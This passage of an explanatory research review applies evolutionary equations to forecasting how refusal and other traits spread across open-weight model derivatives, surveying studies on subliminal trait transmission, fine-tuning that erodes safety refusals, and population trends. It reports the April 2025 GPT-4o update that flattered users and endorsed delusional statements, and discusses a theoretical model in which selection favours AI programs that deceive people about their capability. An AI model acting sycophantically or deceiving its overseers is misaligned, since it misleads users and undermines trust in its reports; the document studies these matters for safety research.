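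The models in these experiments were small, the runs were short, and the internal features had no known meaning. Soubki and colleagues show how an unrewarded trait can spread, but not how often harmful traits accompany high reward in the much longer runs that produce commercial models. They also cite Belyaev's foxes as a precedent, but the foxes' earlier history on Canadian fur farms makes this a weaker case than they suggest.

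### An owl preference passed on through numbers

Developers often train one model on text that another has written. Earlier experiments found that a model can pass on a preference this way even when the text is unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Those experiments covered a single step from one model to another. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the chain to ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*.

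Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls. This first model, the teacher, then wrote 30,000 continuations of random number sequences. A filter removed every continuation that contained words. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, had it write new sequences, and repeated the procedure until generation ten. They did this in three separate lineages.

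To measure the preference, they asked every model the same 20 questions about choosing an animal and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They put each question to the original model 15 times and to each of the others three times:

| | Answers mentioning owls |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| Teachers | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% |

In a control lineage that started without the owl training, the researchers found no sign of the preference after two generations.

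Each model in a lineage had exactly one successor, so there was no selection among models. The whole decline is transmission bias, and it has a direction because every student starts as a copy of the original model. In the breeder's equation, offspring regress towards the current population average, so the average stays where it is when selection stops. Here they regress towards the original model's value, z₀. If a parent with trait value x has offspring that average z₀ + b(x − z₀), then

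Δz̄ = bS − (1 − b)(z̄ − z₀)

The second term pulls the population back even when S is zero. After the first step, the owl lineages kept on average about 90% of the preference per generation. With b = 0.9, z₀ = 0 and a population average of 50%, the trait would fall by 5 percentage points in a generation without selection. To hold it steady, people would have to choose parents that averaged 5.6 points above the population average. Fairly weak selection could therefore maintain a trait that is slowly lost in copying.

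In the experiment, b was not constant. The lineages kept about 86% of the preference per generation between generations one and five, and 93% between five and ten. The preference may be falling slowly to zero or may level off above it, and ten generations are too few to tell which.

A single behavioural test can also miss an inherited preference. The models had trained with a default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. Without it, the generation-ten models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their internal activity was shifted in the same direction as the teachers', by about 27% as much. Vo and colleagues added the internal difference between a generation-ten model and the original model to the original. This made the original mention owls in 19% of its answers at the strongest setting they reported, again without the system prompt.

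The three lineages probably overstate how reliably such traits are passed on, since Vo and colleagues chose two of them for having teachers that produced plenty of usable numbers. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, the share of output that survived the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, so the trait itself did not predict how much each could pass on. A lineage founded by the teacher with the lowest share did not transmit the preference.

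The effect may also be narrower than the result suggests. In earlier number-sequence experiments, it appeared only when teacher and student shared a starting model or behaved very similarly. Some researchers have found subliminal learning only when they trained small adapters, and one group saw it disappear when they trained all of a model's parameters. Most published derivatives start from their parent's parameters rather than a fresh copy of a distant ancestor, so they might keep more of a parent's traits than these students did, but Vo and colleagues did not test this.

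### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, even when the developer doesn't intend it to. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers that excluded all safety-related questions. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests. The share of requests that the model fulfilled rose substantially for all four combinations of model and data.

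To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. Afterward, it complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than before. The loss of refusals therefore came mainly from the unfamiliar content or style of the answers in the two data sets, and much less from the training process itself. Again there was no selection among models, so the experiment measures transmission bias, whose size seems to depend on the data developers choose.

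Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to the base versions, which would have had much less safety training to lose. This makes the size of the loss harder to interpret.

They also repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. In the most variable case, one run's model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and another's fulfilled 82%. These models differ only by chance, so a researcher who fine-tuned each parent model only once could mistake chance for an effect of the data.

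Measuring refusal adds more noise. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a finding that random sampling alone changes whether a model answers or refuses on about a quarter of prompts. Noise in the parents' scores lowers the apparent heritability. If noise made up 20% of the variance in those scores, a true parent-offspring slope of 0.8 would be measured as 0.64. Averaging over many prompts and repeated answers reduces this noise.

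Fine-tuning can weaken one acquired trait much more than others. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that two Llama 3 models with added safety training fulfilled none of the harmful requests in a test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, one fulfilled 86% and the other 60%. Two other acquired abilities, which the researchers tested with science questions and news, declined far less. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data weakened safety only modestly in other models, so neither large nor small losses are a general rule.

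The form of a refusal may affect how long it lasts. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models easily learn a stock refusal because it is the same for every harmful request, and easily lose it for the same reason. They trained some models to give a fixed refusal and others to explain what was wrong with each particular request. They then fine-tuned both kinds on harmless data. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer:

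| Safety training data | Fixed refusal, before | Fixed refusal, after | Specific response, before | Specific response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| SorryBench | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
| BeaverTails | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

The models with specific responses ended up safer in every row, but they had also started safer. In the first row, their harmful answers rose by 30 points, compared with 26 for the models with fixed refusals. The evidence that they retained safety better is stronger in proportional terms. They kept 58%, 33% and 61% of their initially safe answers in the three rows, while the models with fixed refusals kept 50%, 18% and 35%. Even the models with specific responses lost much of their safety in one round of fine-tuning.

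A trait can also stay hidden until later training brings it out. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a study of models that differed only in the data used at the end of their initial training. The models refused similarly after fine-tuning on example answers, but differently after identical post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. A forecast based on the parents' refusal rates would have missed this difference.

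### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval has shifted the behaviour of at least one widely used model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it also endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

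OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

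Two opposing rewards can make the direction of change very sensitive to their weights. Suppose an extra unit of agreeableness lowers the main reward by 0.2 and raises users' ratings by 0.3, and that ratings have a weight of v in the total and the main reward has the rest. The total then changes by

−0.2(1 − v) + 0.3v = 0.5v − 0.2

per unit of agreeableness. Training discourages agreeable answers if v is below 0.4 and encourages them if it is above. Moving v from 0.35 to 0.45 would be enough to reverse the direction, even though users' tastes had stayed the same.

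Selection also acted on the model as a whole. Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, though none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It reversed that decision within days, so the new version's apparent fitness depended on how it was measured and for how long.

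The episode probably involved both selection and transmission bias. Ratings favoured some answers over others during training, which made the new version differ from the old one, and users' approval then helped the new version replace it. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no figures for the separate changes. The update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the ratings without versions that each left out one change.

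## Forecasting how users' choices change a population of models

The breeder's equation can forecast the behaviour of derivative models from the behaviour of the parent models, the number of derivatives each parent has, and the slope of the regression of derivatives' behaviour on their parents' behaviour. Each of the failures seen in animals and plants could also make this forecast wrong.

### A forecast from three models

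Suppose three parent models refuse 90%, 60% and 30% of the harmful requests in a test set, and developers make nine derivatives from them. Suppose also that the parent-offspring slope is 0.8 and that fine-tuning separately lowers refusal by 10 percentage points.

| Parent | Requests the parent refuses | Derivatives | Expected refusal by each derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 74% |
| B | 60% | 2 | 50% |
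| C | 30% | 6 | 26% |

The parents average 60%. Counting each parent once per derivative gives an average of (90 + 2 × 60 + 6 × 30)/9 = 43.3%, so S is −16.7 points. The breeder's equation predicts

R = 0.8 × (−16.7) = −13.3 points

Fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate by another 10 points, for a total change of −23.3 points, so the nine derivatives should refuse 36.7% of the requests on average.

An S based on three parents is weak evidence of what developers want. If they ignored refusal completely, there would still be six equally likely ways to assign 1, 2 and 6 derivatives to the three models, so this S would arise by chance one time in six. The change would be just as real if it came about by chance, but there would be no reason to expect the same S in the next generation.

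Forecasts for later generations also depend on how fine-tuning lowers refusal. It might subtract 10 percentage points from the average each generation, or it might pull every model a fifth of the way towards a refusal rate of 10%. Both assumptions produce exactly the derivatives in the table. Without further selection, the first would take the average from 36.7% to 26.7%, 16.7%, 6.7% and then below zero, which is impossible. The second would take it to 31.3% and then gradually towards 10%.

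### When the score depends on the settings

A model's refusal score depends on its parameters and on how someone runs it, including the system prompt and the sampling settings, which control how random each word choice is. If a popular model has a low score because of its system prompt or sampling settings, its derivatives need not inherit that score.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the effect of the system prompt on 13 models. They gave each model the same requests under eight kinds of prompt, such as ones that told it to answer directly where possible or to refuse anything that might enable harm. They then separated two reasons why a refusal rate might change. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

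d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means that the model separates unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that it is more willing to refuse requests of either kind.

The prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing. It was lower under the prompts that favoured refusing in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, typical of these results, that change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

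Judging by the test statistics, the choice of model accounted for about 40 times as much of the variation in c as the kind of prompt did. A difference of 60 points between two models would probably remain if the prompt changed, but a difference of 5 points between two sibling models might not. The results for the three commercial models are less certain, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested them on only about 30 requests per prompt.

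To see what settings could do to the forecast, suppose that someone retests the three invented parents under one fixed prompt:

| Parent | Original score | Score under the fixed prompt | Effect of its own settings | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | +20 | 1 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 2 |
| C | 30% | 50% | −20 | 6 |

S is now (70 + 120 + 300)/9 − 60 = −5.6 points, and R is −4.4 points instead of −13.3, so two thirds of the change originally forecast was spurious. If all three models had refused 60% under the fixed prompt, the entire change would have been spurious. The error comes from an environmental covariance, like the one between good feeding and early laying in birds.

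But derivatives can sometimes inherit settings. A developer may copy the file that formats conversations along with the parameters, and that file may contain a default system prompt. The derivatives would then keep their parent's score until someone changed the prompt. A forecast should include this effect if it covers behaviour straight after download, but not if it covers behaviour under users' own prompts.

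### When one family becomes popular

Popularity can also correlate with a model's publisher or release date. If developers build on C because it is new, and its low refusal rate comes from its parameters, the derivatives will refuse less, so the forecast of −13.3 points will be right for that generation even though nobody chose C for its refusal rate. But if A's publisher has the popular model next year and the counts become 6, 2 and 1, S will be +16.7 points and R will be +13.3.

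Developers' choices of which models to build on have changed greatly. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the derivatives developers made from them. Models from the French company Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and later fell to 11%. The share of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

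These families also differ in how often they refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests in one test and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8%. If derivatives behaved exactly like these two models, a population made only from Llama would refuse 11.1% of harmless requests, and a population with the two families in their February 2026 proportions would refuse 2.2%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also found that refusal differed greatly between publishers' instruction-trained models, and that one Mistral model complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a test set.

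Developers may have switched for other reasons. Lambert and Brand attribute Qwen's lead to the wide range of sizes and abilities among Alibaba's models. If they are right, the trend in refusal would reverse when a publisher with stricter models offered a better range.

Comparisons within families can help to separate a preference for less refusal from a preference for a publisher. In another invented population, family X is strict and family Y is popular:

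| Model | Requests refused | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 95% | 0 |
| X2 | 85% | 2 |
| Y1 | 35% | 2 |
| Y2 | 25% | 6 |

The mean refusal rate is 60%, and the selection differential S is −21 points. If the models within each family had equal numbers of derivatives, S would still be −18, because family Y has four times as many derivatives as family X. Developers' choices within families account for the other 3 points. If X became the popular family and developers kept the same preferences within each family, S would change to +13.5, but a forecaster who knew only the total of −21 would expect the refusal rate to fall again.

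Users may still choose a model within a family for its size or age instead of how often it refuses. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and easier to use in automated tests. They therefore divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same number of days after release. On this measure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. A forecaster could do the same with derivatives, then check whether models that refuse less still do better than others of the same size and age.

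### Correlated traits, rivals and new models

Developers might also choose C for its skill in mathematics. Refusal would then fall as a correlated response, just as Holstein fertility fell when breeders selected for milk. This fall would depend on skilled models continuing to refuse less. A genetic correlation in animals usually takes generations to change, whereas a company can break the correlation between skill and refusal by publishing one skilled model that refuses often.

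Suppose a new model, D, is as skilled as C and takes half of C's derivatives, so that A, B, C and D have 1, 2, 3 and 3. If D refuses 90% of the requests, the parents average 67.5% and S is only −4.2 points. The same preference for skill now selects only weakly against refusal.

Competition can reduce S even if developers want less refusal. If D refuses 30%, like C, the two models share the same group of developers. The parents now average 52.5%, and S is −9.2 points instead of −16.7. A forecaster who assumes that every model with C's refusal rate will attract six derivatives will predict too large a response.

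Publishing D does not alter C's parameters, so this case differs from that of the hens that lowered their cage-mates' egg output. If C's success led a rival company to train its next model to refuse less, that would be closer to an indirect genetic effect. The family records would not show that influence, because the new model would have no recorded parent.

New base models need their own term in the forecast, just as immigrants did for the great tits. Suppose developers publish three new models alongside the nine derivatives, and the new ones refuse 80% on average. They make up a quarter of the new generation and lie 20 points above the original parents, so the change is

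0.75 × (−23.3) + 0.25 × 20 = −12.5 points

About half of the expected fall has disappeared. If new models made up 54% of the generation, there would be no fall at all.

A new model can quickly gain a large share of use. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was producing 27.2% of the text from open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. A forecast based on counts of derivatives in November could not have predicted this, because the model had not yet been released.

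### Published models and models in use

The average over published models can move very differently from the average over use. In the three-model example, the parents remain available after developers publish the nine derivatives. The average over all twelve models is

(3 × 60 + 9 × 36.7)/12 = 42.5%

which is 17.5 points lower than before. But suppose A, B and C still receive 50%, 30% and 10% of users' requests, and the derivatives share the other 10%. Weighted by use, the refusal rate is

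0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 36.7 = 69.7%

Without the nine derivatives, and with the parents used in the same proportions, the average weighted by use would have been 73.3%. The derivatives lower it by less than 4 points.

Some developers publish derivative models with refusal deliberately removed. A rarely used derivative affects the average over published models as much as a popular one.

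Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. Because downloads are so concentrated, testing the few hundred most downloaded models could reveal more about present use than studying all derivatives.

Lambert and Brand consider the available measures of use strongly correlated with downloads, but this holds better for countries than for companies. Chinese models had about 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 and 73% of the text on OpenRouter in January. Meta's share of that text fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to approximately zero by August (the data cover only the ten most used open models each month), while its Llama models kept about 10% of new derivatives. Refusal differs between companies, so agreement between the measures at the country level is not enough to forecast behaviour.

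None of these measures is a random sample of use. Longpre and colleagues decided against OpenRouter because its users and models are limited and it favours models people cannot reach through other services. Downloads, by contrast, can undercount the use of a model, since a company can download it once and then serve it to millions of people.

China's share of downloads also depends on whether the downloads of derivatives are credited to their base models. Longpre and colleagues, who did not credit them this way, put the share at 17.1% for models created in the year to August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads in the past year. The periods differ, but part of the gap could come from derivatives of Chinese models that developers outside China published.

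### Developers who design the offspring

One objection to the whole approach is that developers design derivative models, whereas animals do not choose their offspring's traits. A developer can decide that a new model should refuse less, and can change that decision next month. On this view, a theory built for blind variation is of no use here.

The Price equation does not require variation to be blind. It holds for designed offspring because it only divides up a change that has already occurred. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls it a notational description of change and uses it to put natural selection and many machine-learning algorithms into one form. He also splits the transmission term in two:

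E(wδ) = Cov(w, δ) + E(δ)

where δ is the difference between a parent's average derivative and the parent itself. In the three-model example, δ is −16 points for A, −10 for B and −4 for C. The average is −10, and the covariance with relative fitness is +3.3 because C has the most derivatives and loses the least. The full change is

−16.7 + 3.3 − 10 = −23.3 points

The first two terms together are the breeder's equation's −13.3, and the third is the general effect of fine-tuning.

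This answers the objection only in part. The identity would also have held if developers had raised refusal by 10 points, but the change would have been −3.3. Predicting the change requires knowing δ in advance, and δ depends on what developers want. Their choices can still be regular enough to estimate. Laufer and colleagues, for example, found that most licence changes went in one direction. But developers may not want the same thing next year, so design makes long forecasts less reliable than a low mutation rate would.

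Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers what might happen if AI systems designed their own successors. In his model, each program produces new programs with fixed probabilities, and lines of descent never lead back to an earlier program. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that amount is the program's fitness.

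Average fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program can design a successor worse than itself, and that successor can do the same. In the long run, a program's success depends on the growth of its whole line of descent, and the same is true of open-weight models. A parent with 13 compressed copies that nobody builds on may have less lasting influence than one with two fine-tunes that many developers use.

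Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy keeps its parent's fitness and can only copy itself. Published models are a little like locked copies, because anyone can go back to an old one. But unlike a locked copy's fitness, a published model's popularity falls as newer models appear. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect that the most popular open-weight models will keep getting better by the standard people use to choose them.

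Harris's result about deception is more relevant to users' choices. Suppose people reward a program both for being capable and for deceiving them about how capable it is, and the two rewards add together. If programs inherit capability and deception independently, selection drives both to their highest reachable levels. Users' ratings could create this kind of reward, as the agreeable GPT-4o update suggests. Harris concludes that objective tests may be safer than human judgement for deciding which programs reproduce, although programs could still learn to exploit the tests.

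The assumption that capability and deception are independent matters a good deal. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 5. If a program can have the maximum of both, selection leads to a total of 15. But if the most capable programs cannot deceive and the best deceiver gets only 6 units from capability, their totals are 10 and 11, and selection favours the less capable program. Harris's model also leaves out merging, communication between AI systems and strategic interaction between lineages. Open-weight models are already being merged, so his results do not apply directly to them.

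### What a better forecast would measure

Forecasters have to measure the parents' behaviour under the same conditions. Al Hasan and Biswas switched off random sampling and used each model's own conversation format where it had one. Two of the 21 tested models, one Llama and one Qwen, also judged every answer. The judges agreed well on which harmless requests a model had refused but much less on which answers were unsafe, so refusal is the easier trait to forecast.

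Refusal is also an incomplete measure of safety. Airavata, a Hindi-language model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Fraser and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused more often than the open models they tested, but that some of its answers were threatening or abusive. A useful forecast would therefore also include a separate score for how harmful a model's answers are.

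Fine-tuned models sometimes produce nonsense, which makes their safety scores hard to interpret. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples in which fine-tuning made answers so incoherent that the safety judgement was unreliable. If a judge counted nonsense as harmless, a broken model would seem to have inherited or even gained safety. Researchers can reduce this problem by also testing the models' general ability.

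Forecasters also need to estimate the part of a parent's behaviour that its derivatives inherit. Dairy breeders estimate this for a bull from his daughters. Researchers could similarly fine-tune every parent model on the same few data sets, repeat each run with different random seeds, and average the refusal rates of each parent's resulting models. The covariance between these averages and the number of derivatives that developers later publish from each parent would correspond to the covariance in the secondary theorem. It would exclude the effects of a parent's system prompt, because every test would use the same prompt.

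These standard fine-tunes would still differ from the ones developers make. The transmission term should therefore come from real pairs of parent models and their derivatives, with separate estimates for compressed copies, fine-tunes and merges. These estimates need updating as developers' aims and data change.

### Testing a forecast on later snapshots

Nobody appears to have published a test of such a forecast. A test would have to predict the average behaviour of a later generation of open-weight models from their parents' behaviour, and compare the prediction with the models developers later made.

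The nearest published work predicts popularity alone. Bhandari and colleagues adapted a formula for citations of scientific papers to the number of fine-tunes of a base model:

c(t) = exp[λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)] − 1

Here c(t) is the total number of fine-tunes t months after release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ sets how soon growth comes, σ sets how long it lasts, and λ sets the final total. That total is e^λ − 1, so a modest error in λ produces a large error in the forecast. A λ of 3 gives 19 fine-tunes, and a λ of 4 gives 54.

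The curve fitted most models' past growth reasonably well, but for some the estimates of λ were 100,000 or more. Fitting past growth is also much easier than predicting future growth. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues expected DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million by 23 May 2026, more than a year later, so the forecast was over 50 times too high. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the earlier part of their data, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

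One likely cause is that early growth does not last. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Someone who fits a curve during the rapid phase has little evidence about where growth will level off.

Much of the data for a behavioural test already exists. Laufer and colleagues have published their records of model families, and Longpre and colleagues have released weekly downloads for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Lambert and Brand have recorded public download counts every day since July 2025. The test still lacks a large set of behavioural scores measured under the same conditions.

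The counts would need cleaning first. Lambert and Brand leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people have merely repackaged for local use. Even so, they attribute an outlier in the derivative shares for June 2024 mostly to spam, so an S calculated for that month would partly measure spam.

Timing is also a problem. After the drought on Daphne Major, biologists could measure S among the surviving finches before the next generation hatched. The number of derivatives of a model is known only after developers have published them, when anyone can test the derivatives directly. Using the final counts would save some testing but would not predict anything, so a forecast has to estimate the next S from earlier choices.

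Researchers could therefore fix a date, such as July 2025, and use only earlier records to estimate S within and between families, the parent-offspring slope, the transmission term and the share of new base models. They would publish the forecast before testing any later models, then measure the average in a random sample of later derivatives. If refusal rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, 200 independent derivatives would give a standard error of 25/√200 = 1.8 points, small enough to distinguish a change of −13 from one of −23. The error would be larger if many derivatives were siblings.

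The forecast should also beat two simpler ones, that nothing will change and that the last period's change will repeat. Researchers could then rerun the forecast with the S that developers' choices actually produced. If the forecast failed with the estimated S but succeeded with the actual one, they had misjudged which models would become popular. If it failed with both, their assumptions about inheritance, fine-tuning or new base models would be at fault.
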